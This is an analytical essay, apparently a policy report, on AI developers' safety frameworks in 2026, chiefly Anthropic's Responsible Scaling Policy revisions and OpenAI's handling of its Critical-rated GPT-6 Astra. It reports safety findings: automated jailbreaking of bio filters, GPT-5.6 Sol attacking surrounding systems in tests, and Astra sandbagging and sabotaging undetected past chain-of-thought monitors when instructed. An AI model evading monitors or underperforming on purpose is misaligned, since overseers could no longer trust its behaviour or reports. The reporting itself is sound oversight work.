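On April 2, 2026, Anthropic declared the first two goals achieved. They required it only to choose and begin some security projects and to write a report, and it had been highly confident of doing both. As a follow-up to the report, Anthropic had promised to set a new goal on data retention within six weeks or announce that it wouldn't. On May 5 it announced that it would not set one, because it was already running a major project on retention and thought its internal processes would keep that project on track.

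The jailbreak goal was harder, and the company had only moderate confidence in it. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around the filters that block help with biological weapons, and it wanted an internal method that could match the hundreds of people in that program. It tested its automated system on eight of the program's questions against three generations of filters, for a total of 24 comparisons. According to Anthropic, the system matched the best human submission in one comparison and beat it in the other 23. The system took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the human participants. The result is impressive and came almost three months early, but Anthropic ran the comparison itself and has not yet published the detailed account it promised.

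Both security prototypes were due on September 30. For the isolated research environment, Anthropic built test versions to see how much strict isolation would reduce productivity, and listed the controls it needed. It didn't work on physical security to match because it prioritized other tasks. The other prototype checks that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, which would reveal any tampering with the model. While building it, Anthropic began signing all its internal model traffic, which exposed one rare, harmless fault.

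The alignment goal, which had a target date of October 1, fared worst, and Anthropic retired it on October 19. Anthropic had kept an up-to-date public version of the constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. It had also run alignment assessments and used evidence from interpretability in its recent system cards. It had tested its alignment arguments against deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than planned. It had also promised to systematically check samples of its training data, but it stopped doing so routinely because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed.

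That may be a sensible use of staff time, but the company had missed part of its own goal and recorded the goal's status as "Retired". It set no new alignment goal and no date for one, saying only that it was reflecting on which goals would be most effective.

Five goals remained open on October 19, none of them yet due. The largest is the list of security improvements, which Anthropic extended that day to cover the physical security of its datacenters. Under the monitoring goal, the company would centralize records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious conduct by employees or models. Under the goal on attacks, it would build a system that investigates misuse across many accounts with little or no human help, starting with cyberattacks on some of its products. For the two new policy goals, Anthropic will explain how governments could support outside evaluators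 who work inside AI companies, and may propose ways to control the speed of AI development.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4 and the events after them

Anthropic amended version 3.0 four times in less than five months, and three of the four amendments redrew a threshold.

In version 3.1, of April 2, Anthropic clarified when a model counts as having automated AI research. Version 3.0 had set the threshold at compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the overall speed of progress in AI capabilities. It also stated more clearly that it could pause even where the policy didn't require it.

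Version 3.2, of April 29, gave the Trust its powers over outside reviews. Version 3.3, of May 26, changed the threshold for novel weapons. Under version 3.0, a model would cross it by significantly helping a team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Version 3.3 requires more help from the model, which must substitute for one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists a team would otherwise need to recruit, but it lowers the required damage to a level comparable to COVID-19.

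Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 8, 2026) revised the threshold for automated research. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation.

Anthropic also decided that AI tools would not cross the threshold, which it intends to mark the beginning of runaway improvement, if they only made up for a slowdown in other sources of progress. Suppose progress would have slowed from ninefold a year to threefold without AI's help, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. The tools have doubled the speed, since two years of threefold progress also make ninefold, but outsiders see no acceleration. Anthropic's choice is defensible, but a company whose models account for half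 of its progress could stay under the threshold indefinitely, as long as other sources of progress keep slowing down.

The remaining changes in version 3.4 concern the Risk Reports. Anthropic must now give the fully unredacted version to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance, and must disclose each redaction in the public version.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses the argument-based approach, supporting its case on misaligned models with eight claims. These include that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. This is close to the affirmative case that the old threshold would have required, and Anthropic wrote it without resolving whether a model could replace a junior researcher. In late October, thezvi reported that METR had questioned Anthropic's methodology in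 a Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low.

The most important later event came on November 30, when Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had moved the first stage of training for its next frontier model from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had raised the safety and security standards it required before training and needed at least six weeks to meet them. It was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the essay as announcing a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

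Version 1.0 had promised this kind of delay, in which training waits for better safeguards. The delay counts against the fear that Anthropic would never slow down once it had dropped that promise. But Anthropic itself chose the standard, when to delay and for how long, so nobody outside the company could have predicted the delay or objected if it hadn't happened.

According to another November report, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. The Techkoll report is an AI-written news summary in Swedish and is too weak a source to support any claim about which threshold was involved.

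### Whether any duty to define the next tier remains

Version 3.4 does not require Anthropic to define future safeguards by a particular event or date. It no longer includes the 2025 duty to reconsider all the thresholds at each upgrade, or the promise to describe a threshold's safeguards before training or deploying a model that reaches it. Anthropic hopes its recommendations to the industry will become more specific over time and accepts that earlier thresholds might be sensible, but it sets no deadline for either.

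Anthropic must still maintain a Roadmap and set new goals when it achieves the old ones, but the policy doesn't specify how soon it must set them or what they must cover. Anthropic completed its policy goal in July and took 103 days to publish the replacements. In October, it left alignment without a goal.

The goals are still tied to capability at the automated-research threshold, where Anthropic's own plan consists mostly of goals from the Roadmap. The company thinks its models could plausibly reach that threshold as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have achieved most of the goals by then. But the largest security goal isn't due until July 1, 2027, which could be months after the models reach the threshold, and the alignment work in the same plan no longer has a corresponding goal.

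### Dates compared with capability triggers

Outsiders can check whether Anthropic meets a dated goal. Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase of its isolation project only ten days before it was due. The timing resembled that of the ASL-4 withdrawal, but Anthropic's public log showed the old date, the new date and the reason for the change.

A dated goal falls due on the same day however fast AI progresses. The first Roadmap goals are dated February 19, 2026, and some were due on January 1, 2027, 316 days later. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that effective compute had been growing about 35-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow about 22-fold before the goals fell due. A trigger set at every fourfold increase, like the one in Anthropic's earlier testing schedule, would go off about every 142 days, or twice in that period. If progress doubled in speed, which the automated-research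 threshold is meant to detect, the trigger would go off about every 71 days, or four times.

Triggers have the opposite weakness, because the people best placed to recognize that one has been met work for the company that would bear the burden of responding. Anthropic had this problem with AI R&D-4 in February 2026 and in its repeated attempts to define automated research, a definition it was still redrafting in July.

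Most Roadmap goals are tasks, such as building a prototype or publishing a proposal, and none is defined by what the next model can do. A company could therefore complete every goal on time and still lack adequate protection for that model. The 2023 promise had the advantage of requiring safeguards that fit the next level of danger.

Anthropic could have promised to publish the next tier's safeguards by a fixed date or when a model clearly exceeds a named existing one, whichever comes first. The date would keep the company from using doubtful test results to postpone the work, and the comparison would bring the deadline forward if progress were fast. Anthropic has already used dates in the Roadmap and a comparison with Opus 4.5 in its promise of sabotage reports.

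## OpenAI's Critical tier and the next tier at other developers

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed in the top tier of its safety framework. Anthropic had by then abandoned its ASL-4 standard unfinished, so Astra is the clearest case of a model reaching a tier whose safeguards a company had left undefined. OpenAI's rule was to stop development until it had defined them, and it had never set a deadline for doing so.

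### What OpenAI wrote about Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a policy the company first published in December 2023. It covers three kinds of dangerous ability and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical when it creates an unprecedented kind of threat.

| Category | High | Critical |
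|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or engineers or synthesizes a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of important vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
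| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model. Critical capabilities "require safeguards even during the development of the covered system", whether or not the company plans to release it. This distinction is sensible because a model that can break into hardened systems could do serious damage from inside the company's test environment.

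The framework doesn't describe the Critical safeguards. In a six-page appendix, OpenAI gave examples of High safeguards, such as training models to refuse dangerous requests, checking customers' identities, limiting a model's internet access and having several people approve changes to critical infrastructure. For Critical, OpenAI's instruction in all three categories is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

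OpenAI's halt rule works like a next-tier deadline set as late as possible. Under Anthropic's 2023 promise, a definition of the safeguards would have been due one tier early. OpenAI needed one only when a model reached the threshold, and had to halt if it didn't have one. OpenAI didn't say how detailed the specification had to be or whether it had to publish it.

Other passages in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework come closer to a schedule. OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and would "expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". It promised to start work on safeguards once a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision, and to review the framework at least once a year. On self-improvement, it noted that by the time it reached High, it would need to have made significant progress on the large investments in safety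 and security required at Critical. Anthropic reasoned similarly in 2023, using the arrival of one tier to check preparations for the next. But OpenAI made this point in its description of the risk, and the only safeguard it listed for High self-improvement was the High security standard.

So OpenAI expected to update the framework in time and was obliged to stop if it hadn't specified the safeguards, but it had not committed to writing them by a set event or date.

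OpenAI ran its standard tests before deployment and promised to test a model earlier only if its forecasts justified it. This schedule made a late discovery likely, because a company that tests mainly before release may not learn that a model is Critical until most of the development that called for safeguards is over.

OpenAI's leadership also decides whether the rule applies. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board may reverse it. If another developer releases a Critical model without comparable protection, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards, provided it says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than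 the other developer.

### Stein-Perlman's reading in 2025

When the framework came out, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, wrote in his newsletter, AI Lab Watch, that the response to Critical capabilities was important and that OpenAI "hasn't yet figured out" what it would be (*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*).

Stein-Perlman didn't think the High standard was clear either. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI had introduced the new version as having stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. He objected that the phrase sets no level of assurance and would fit any dangerous capability. If he was right, OpenAI couldn't define a Critical standard by making the High one stricter, because the High standard had no measurable level to raise.

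Stein-Perlman also criticized OpenAI for not mentioning a safety buffer like the one in Anthropic's first policy, and for saying less about forecasting capabilities than it had in 2023. Both criticisms matter for Astra. He thought behavioral tests couldn't give strong evidence that a model isn't scheming, since a model could misbehave so rarely that it never does so during testing. But he welcomed the new attention to misaligned models inside the company, which had received only one sentence in the 2023 version. He generally distrusted OpenAI and expected its leaders to do whatever they wanted. His point about Critical doesn't depend on that distrust, because anyone can check it against the framework's table of thresholds.

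### Six months at High

In February 2026 OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. If it had made a promise like Anthropic's, it would have had to define its Critical cyber safeguards by then, six months before the first warning about Astra.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch during those months, and for GPT-5.6 it added detectors that look for signs of misuse in the model's internal activity. OpenAI could build on this work in August, but the work improved protections for High models, and the company had still not published a Critical standard.

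OpenAI had an opportunity to define its Critical safeguards in May. On May 28, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new framework has three tiers for cyberattacks, and its description of Tier 3 repeats the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold almost word for word. But it lists the safeguards for all models together, without saying which ones a Tier 3 model would need. Seventy-one days after the announcement, OpenAI said that Astra might have reached that level.

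The company said it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. Anthropic took the same cautious approach when it applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4.

### Astra from August 7 to September 3

OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra on the night of August 6, after a few days of internal tests, and published it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

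| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced | Safeguards it had defined | When it defined them |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | It couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, and paused Astra activities that didn't meet the new controls | Isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, stronger protection of the weights, monitoring of all uses of Astra as an agent | In response to the finding or shortly before it; OpenAI was still putting some in place |
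| August 18 | A two-week pause in some training and a continuing hold on its largest planned run | Detailed rules on isolation, security testing and monitoring | Mostly in the weeks after an incident in July; one monitoring rule on August 7 |
| September 1 | Astra was Critical, and its safeguards were sufficient for release | Two general requirements, covering misuse and unauthorized actions by the model | Published with the verdict, 25 days after the first warning |
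| September 3 | Release began | A full list of protections for development and release | Published with the release |

The August 18 post, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), gives the best account of when the requirements came into being. OpenAI gave two reasons for them, the possibility that Astra was Critical and a separate incident in July involving the AI company Hugging Face. Astra had no part in that incident. Right after it, the company paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could run code or reach the internet. Over the following weeks it "defined and started implementing" stronger rules for that work:

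- Workloads that run code written by a model must have stronger isolation.
- Higher-risk workloads must have enough separation from the internet that breaking into one of them doesn't by itself open a way out.
- OpenAI tests these boundaries continuously against simulated attacks.

By August 18, the company required its strictest level of protection for any work with Astra or cyber models. Some of Astra's training and testing met that level, but a significant number of tasks were still on hold.

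Before August 7, OpenAI already required its new monitoring for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and during tests that use tools. On August 7 it extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Detectors check each token, or piece of text, that the model produces and pass suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimated that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

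These are real safeguards, and OpenAI accepted delays to put them in place. But the isolation rules resulted from an incident with other models rather than a plan for the Critical tier, and OpenAI named them as protection for Astra only when it had reason to think Astra was already dangerous. Nobody outside the company knows when Astra acquired the abilities that the August tests measured, and it may have had them for weeks by then.

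On August 28, after putting the new requirements in place, OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra. Four days later it designated Astra Critical. The evidence included a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 newer flaws. Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led trials, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

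### Whether OpenAI followed the halt rule

According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it would slow development of Astra until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required. But the framework requires a halt. The public record shows that OpenAI stopped many Astra activities but continued others that met the new controls.

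OpenAI has a reasonable defense. On August 7 it had only failed to rule out reaching the threshold, and it made the formal designation on September 1. The rule requires a halt only until the company has specified the safeguards, and OpenAI announced a list of controls on the day it announced the problem. On this reading, the halt could begin and end within hours, after which OpenAI had to stop only the work that didn't yet meet the list.

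That defense makes the rule very weak. If a company can end a halt by naming some controls, an unwritten tier hardly slows it down, and the quality of the controls depends on what its engineers can devise at short notice. The delay in the formal designation is also a weak defense. OpenAI's framework already said that models forecast to reach Critical need additional safeguards during development, and in May the company had described treating models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. The fairest conclusion is that OpenAI partly followed the purpose of the rule, because it held back the work it considered unsafe but did not halt completely.

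It was clearer that OpenAI had not met the expectation that it would update the framework first. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company was still rewriting the document as its models approached or reached the critical thresholds. In a post that day, OpenAI said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the framework's April 2025 update, which contained no Critical safeguards, so OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and approved its release under that version.

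The September 1 post came closest to supplying them. It required safeguards to robustly prevent malicious users from using the model to develop new attacks on hardened critical systems, and to rapidly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. The second requirement applies inside the company as well as after release.

These requirements describe the right dangers but don't specify how much protection is enough. Under its own procedure, OpenAI is supposed to choose a measure for each safeguard and a level it must reach, but the post gave results without those levels. In a set of attempts to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about a fifth as many got through. That is a large improvement, and OpenAI has further layers behind the refusals, including classifiers and checks on suspicious accounts.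 But a reader can't tell whether 85 percent would have been too low, or why 91.5 percent was sufficient for a model of this kind.

The evidence about the model's own behavior was stronger. OpenAI gave models very hard tasks in a simulated test with tempting targets, to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56 percent of tests with its production safeguards off, and Astra never did. Behavioral tests still have the limitation that Stein-Perlman described.

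Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported a finding that weakens one of the company's main safeguards. Much of the monitoring reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Astra controls that reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stressed that these results came from tests in which it gave that instruction, and that Astra was otherwise less likely than Sol to break safety rules. It also concluded that it needs ways of checking alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought.

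OpenAI also limited the release. Fortune (2026) reported that only a few partners would get access to Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities. For everyone else, the company expected its safeguards to interfere with some legitimate work at first.

OpenAI took 27 days to go from the first warning to the start of the release, whereas Anthropic had spent 20 months preparing its ASL-3 measures. The two periods aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI was building on safeguards it already had. But defining, building, testing and approving a top tier of protection in four weeks leaves outsiders little time to examine the standard before the company judges its own model by it.

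### What changed after the release

OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, and later acknowledged that the pause had hurt it competitively. On September 28, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

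By November 18, OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, internal use and external release. A safety review takes place before a model advances. During research, the company trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It had also held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

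A review at each stage avoids a weakness of the Critical tier. Under the 2025 framework, the strictest duties begin when the company decides that a model has crossed a threshold. A stage is easier to identify, since a model either has permission to leave the research environment or doesn't. But the standard for passing a review can change from one model to the next, and OpenAI hasn't said in advance what standard a more dangerous model would have to meet.

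OpenAI released its next Critical model on November 5. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that a few vetted customers had received the model, which is designed to discover software vulnerabilities and write attacks that use them. OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. Refusals can't be the main protection for a model whose purpose is to write exploits, so OpenAI relies on choosing who may use it. The same threshold therefore calls for different safeguards in different products, which makes it hard to write a complete Critical standard in advance.

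On November 30 OpenAI proposed that developers across the industry demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior, an ability that had declined in Astra. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is a direct function of cross-entropy loss, which Anthropic suggested in 2023 for tracking effective compute.

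A shared measure could help with the problem of late discovery. If developers agreed on a perplexity score at which certain safeguards are due and published their scores, outsiders could see a company approaching it. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* noted that OpenAI had published its progress even though that information is competitively sensitive. But a perplexity score doesn't measure whether a model can break into hardened systems, so developers would still need specific tests, and OpenAI proposed using perplexity alongside other evaluations. The proposal requires safeguards before each new threshold but doesn't set a deadline for defining them.

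By the end of November, OpenAI had apparently not published the revision of the Preparedness Framework that it announced in August. If so, the published instruction for Critical is still the one from April 2025. OpenAI has since described cybersecurity safeguards in separate posts, but it has published no comparable account for biology or self-improvement, where the rule is still to halt.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

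Among other large developers, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks in February 2025, xAI published a finished version in August, and Google DeepMind released its third version in September. The companies may have replaced these versions since, partly because California and the European Union now ask frontier developers for such documents.

| Developer | Highest tier | Safeguards described in advance | Deadline for describing the rest |
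|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | One or more "critical capability levels" for each danger | A recommended level of security for many of them, and automated monitoring for models that begin to reason deceptively | None |
| Meta | Critical | Stop development, limit access to a few experts and protect the model against theft | None |
| Microsoft | Critical | An outline of likely security measures, such as hardened workstations and limits on how fast data can leave | None |
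| Amazon | A single critical threshold for each danger | Security and deployment measures required before release | None, and no further tier |
| xAI | No ascending tiers | Test scores and safeguards for the models it was releasing | None |

Google DeepMind went furthest in describing safeguards for abilities its models didn't yet have, partly because it could refer to a scale of security levels that RAND had already published. DeepMind was less specific about models that reason in ways humans can't monitor, and treated the necessary measures as a subject for research.

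Meta's approach is the closest to OpenAI's, since its main response to a Critical model is to stop development. Microsoft said that security practices for such models needed more work, but it also named the measures it expected to need. Anthropic made a similar guess about ASL-4 in 2023, but it also promised to define that tier. Amazon and xAI did not mention any tier beyond the one each had described.

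None of the five promised to define the next tier by a set event or date. Before the later versions appeared, Stein-Perlman called the other companies' frameworks "quite inadequate too", without explaining why or singling out any company.

xAI did miss a deadline in 2025, but it was for publishing a framework at all. The company had joined other developers at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 in pledging to publish one before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. It brought out a draft that month and said it would publish a revised version within three months. May passed without one, and the finished framework appeared in August. Because xAI had named a period of three months, outsiders could see that it was late without knowing anything about its models. But the promise said nothing about more capable models, and once xAI had published the framework, it had no further deadline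 to meet.

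## Whether a deadline ends the claim that planning is premature

Among the large developers, only Anthropic said it was too early to define its next tier of safeguards and also set a deadline for defining it. Its 2023 promise, unlike the other frameworks, can therefore be used to test whether a company can still claim that planning is premature once its own deadline has arrived.

### The argument in steps

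1. A company says that it is too early to specify a tier of safeguards.
2. It names an event by which it will specify them.
3. The event happens.
4. From then on, the company can't excuse a missing specification by repeating that it is too early. It needs a new reason.

The last step holds because the company knew its knowledge was incomplete when it chose the deadline. Anthropic expected experience with ASL-3 models to change its ideas about ASL-4, yet it promised to define ASL-4 before training its first ASL-3 model. It had accepted that it would write the definition without some of the relevant knowledge, so that gap alone could not later count as a new reason to call planning premature.

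A company may set such a deadline because it expects to know enough by then, or because it thinks that by then an imperfect definition will be better than none. It can cite slow research as a reason for missing the deadline only in the first case, because in the second the models that made the definition urgent have arrived anyway. Anthropic's promise seems closer to the second case, since the company wanted guardrails to cover its next model at every point.

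The argument applies only to a company that committed to define its next safeguards by a certain event. OpenAI and Meta named no such event, so the argument doesn't show that they should have planned earlier. Setting a deadline also doesn't make planning feasible. If defining the safeguards is still impossible at the deadline, the company faces whatever consequence it attached to missing it. Under version 1.0 that was a halt to training, so if the company had said it was too early to write the safeguards, it would also have been admitting that it was too early to train the model.

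Anthropic did give a new reason in March 2025, when it said that thresholds don't come in levels, but by July 2026 it was citing uncertainty again. In version 3.4 of its policy, it wrote that "at this point in AI's rapid development" it couldn't give highly specific detail about future tests or safeguards. It had by then run models under ASL-3 protections for more than a year, so it could no longer blame a lack of such experience. It also objected that lists of controls are too rigid, but if such lists are always too rigid, waiting won't help. The problem with specifying tests may be temporary, but Anthropic named no event that would end it, so its claim that planning is premature now has no end date.

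### When the new reason is a good one

A company may discover that it set its tiers badly, and it would be foolish to make it finish defining a level that nobody thinks makes sense. Anthropic had good reason to think that AI models become skilled at biology and at AI research at different times.

The argument allows for this, because it requires a new reason without assuming that none exists. But a new reason excuses only the unfinished work it explains. Anthropic stopped planning a single set of ASL-4 tests because the abilities were badly grouped, but that doesn't explain why the ASL-4 security standard was still missing.

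Williams and Freund defend a different sort of reason, arguing that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. They were discussing a pause and very expensive safeguards, though, not the duty to write a standard. A company that cites cost also concedes that the tier is clear enough for a rough cost estimate.

### Tiers beyond the next one

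A deadline that covers only one tier does little to reassure someone worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. In version 1.0, Anthropic did not try to define anything above ASL-4, noting only that systems able to survive indefinitely against concerted human resistance, or to automate scientific research entirely, might belong there. A company could truthfully say every year that such systems are still two tiers away, until it reaches the tier just below them.

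The best reply is that the promise covered each tier in turn. Anthropic would define ASL-5 evaluations before training ASL-4 models "and so forth", so a company that kept moving to higher tiers would have to define each one. At each deadline, it could no longer claim that planning for that tier was premature.

A chain of deadlines is a poor guarantee if progress accelerates. Suppose a company takes twelve months to get from one tier to the next, then six, then three, halving each time. All the later tiers would arrive within 24 months (12 + 6 + 3 + …), and each deadline would leave half as much time as the last. A chain also ends when the company stops adding tiers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no threshold above automated research, so it sets no deadline for planning what follows.

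This objection largely succeeds. A deadline for defining the next tier can't replace early work on the most capable systems, though a company could make the deadline cover more by requiring a full definition of the next tier and an outline of the one after that. Anthropic came close in 2023, when it defined ASL-3 in full and described ASL-4 in terms it presented as speculation, but it never promised an outline of later tiers.

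### Who decides that the event has happened

A company can reject the argument's third step by denying that the event has occurred. The company holds and interprets the test results, and it bears the burden if it concludes that the event has occurred.

Anthropic's earlier rule, which treated any model the company couldn't clear as over the threshold, partly addresses this problem. A company under such a rule has to admit only that it isn't sure whether its model is dangerous. The upgrade that follows is also public, so outsiders could tell in May 2025 that Anthropic had reached ASL-3 in at least one sense.

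The rule shifts the dispute to how sure a company must be, and outsiders can't see much of that. Anthropic has since made outside review of its Risk Reports compulsory, but only when a report covers "highly capable" models and the public version leaves out important information. A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the automated-research threshold, so the requirement wouldn't apply if Anthropic wrongly decided that a model was still below it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at any time, and this is the only power in the policy that could be used to test such a decision against the company's wishes.

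The objection is decisive where a company says nothing, and much weaker where the company has announced the event itself.

### Defining a threshold and planning for it

On the narrowest reading of its promise, Anthropic met the ASL-4 deadline by publishing thresholds, although it had no ASL-4 standard. A critic could conclude that a deadline like this gets a company to describe the danger without protecting against it.

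A company that promises to define a threshold can no longer claim that defining it is premature, but it can still claim that planning the safeguards is. Once it has defined the threshold, however, it has less excuse for not writing the safeguards, because it knows which ability would be dangerous and in whose hands, and therefore what the safeguards are for. It may not know which safeguards will work, but its plan can list candidates for research and testing.

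Anthropic had shown what such a plan looks like. On October 15, 2024, seven months before it activated the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic published what it called non-binding descriptions of its future ASL-3 safeguards. To prevent misuse, it planned four layers:

- controls on who gets access, with vetting for partners who need looser restrictions
- classifiers that check prompts and answers in real time
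- slower monitoring that passes suspicious material from a cheap model to a stronger one
- a procedure for finding new jailbreaks and patching them quickly

It listed 17 groups of security controls. For example, staff would need a colleague's approval for temporary access to the weights, and fake weights would serve as bait for intruders. Many of the measures were already in place.

Anthropic could publish all this early because it didn't promise to follow the plan exactly. Not promising this removes much of the worry that an early plan will lock a company into the wrong safeguards. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it published nothing comparable for ASL-4, and its 2023 guess remained its fullest public description of that tier.

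### How much time a one-tier deadline leaves

A deadline set one tier ahead may also come too late even if the company meets it, because planning takes time. In 2023, Anthropic guessed that adequate ASL-4 security would probably need new research and "multiple years of advance planning". It activated ASL-3 protections on May 22, 2025. On February 10, 2026, a little under nine months later, it announced that it was having difficulty ruling out a higher threshold, AI R&D-4. The true interval was shorter, because Anthropic had already reported the same difficulty in the system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5.

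If "multiple years" means at least two, the interval was only about a third of the time Anthropic thought it needed. To finish a two-year plan by February 10, 2026, Anthropic would have had to start in February 2024, less than five months after it published the policy and 15 months before it reached ASL-3.

Version 2.2 required only ASL-3 security at AI R&D-4, so Anthropic didn't need ASL-4 security in February 2026. The 264 days therefore show only how quickly a model can approach the next threshold in one domain. The estimate of several years was also part of a sketch that Anthropic expected to change, and a model may not have crossed a threshold even when it is difficult to rule out.

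AI R&D-5 is a fairer comparison because it did call for at least ASL-4 security. Its closest successor is the automated-research threshold, which Anthropic thought its models could plausibly reach as soon as early 2027. That is 19 to 22 months after the ASL-3 activation, though the date is a forecast and Anthropic has revised the threshold since 2025. The ASL-3 safeguards, which meet a lower standard, took at least 20 months to prepare.

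Requiring a company to define a tier's safeguards by the time it reaches the previous tier leaves enough time only if the gap between tiers is at least as long as the safeguards take to prepare. If preparation takes 24 months and tiers are nine months apart, the company would have to define each tier about three tiers ahead. It could instead work back from a forecast. If it expects a model to reach the threshold in three years and the safeguards take two years to prepare, it would need to define them within one year. Anthropic promised in version 1.0 of its policy to forecast each new model's capabilities before training it, including the likelihood of reaching the next level, but it kept the forecasts internal and treated them as guidance for its leaders.

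### The European Union's rule on tiers

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies that sign it to define measurable tiers for each serious risk they identify, based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The chapter is part of the code of practice for general-purpose AI that the Commission published in July 2025, which is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies must also describe, at a high level, the safeguards they would need at each tier, and estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier their existing models have reached. They may use other criteria where tiers don't suit a risk, but not for the risks that the chapter itself specifies.

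Each time a new model reaches the top tier, the company must add another tier above it, and it must confirm its framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. Signatories therefore can't argue that it is too early to say anything about the next tier. The timeline estimates also give a company the forecast it would need to decide when to start preparing. The independent experts who led the drafting named Claude Opus 4 among the models these obligations cover.

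But a high-level description can give very little detail, and the company decides where to place the unreached tier. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to comply with this code, but doesn't say there which safeguards its highest cyber tier would need. That fits poorly with a rule requiring a description at each tier. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance document for its legal duties, as Williams and Freund note, so dropping the higher ASL tiers from its own policy didn't release it from legal requirements to describe future risks.

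### What would make a deadline hold

A deadline is hard to evade if outsiders can check the trigger, the company has named what it will deliver, missing the deadline has an automatic consequence, and someone outside the company must approve changes. None of the three arrangements below has all four features.

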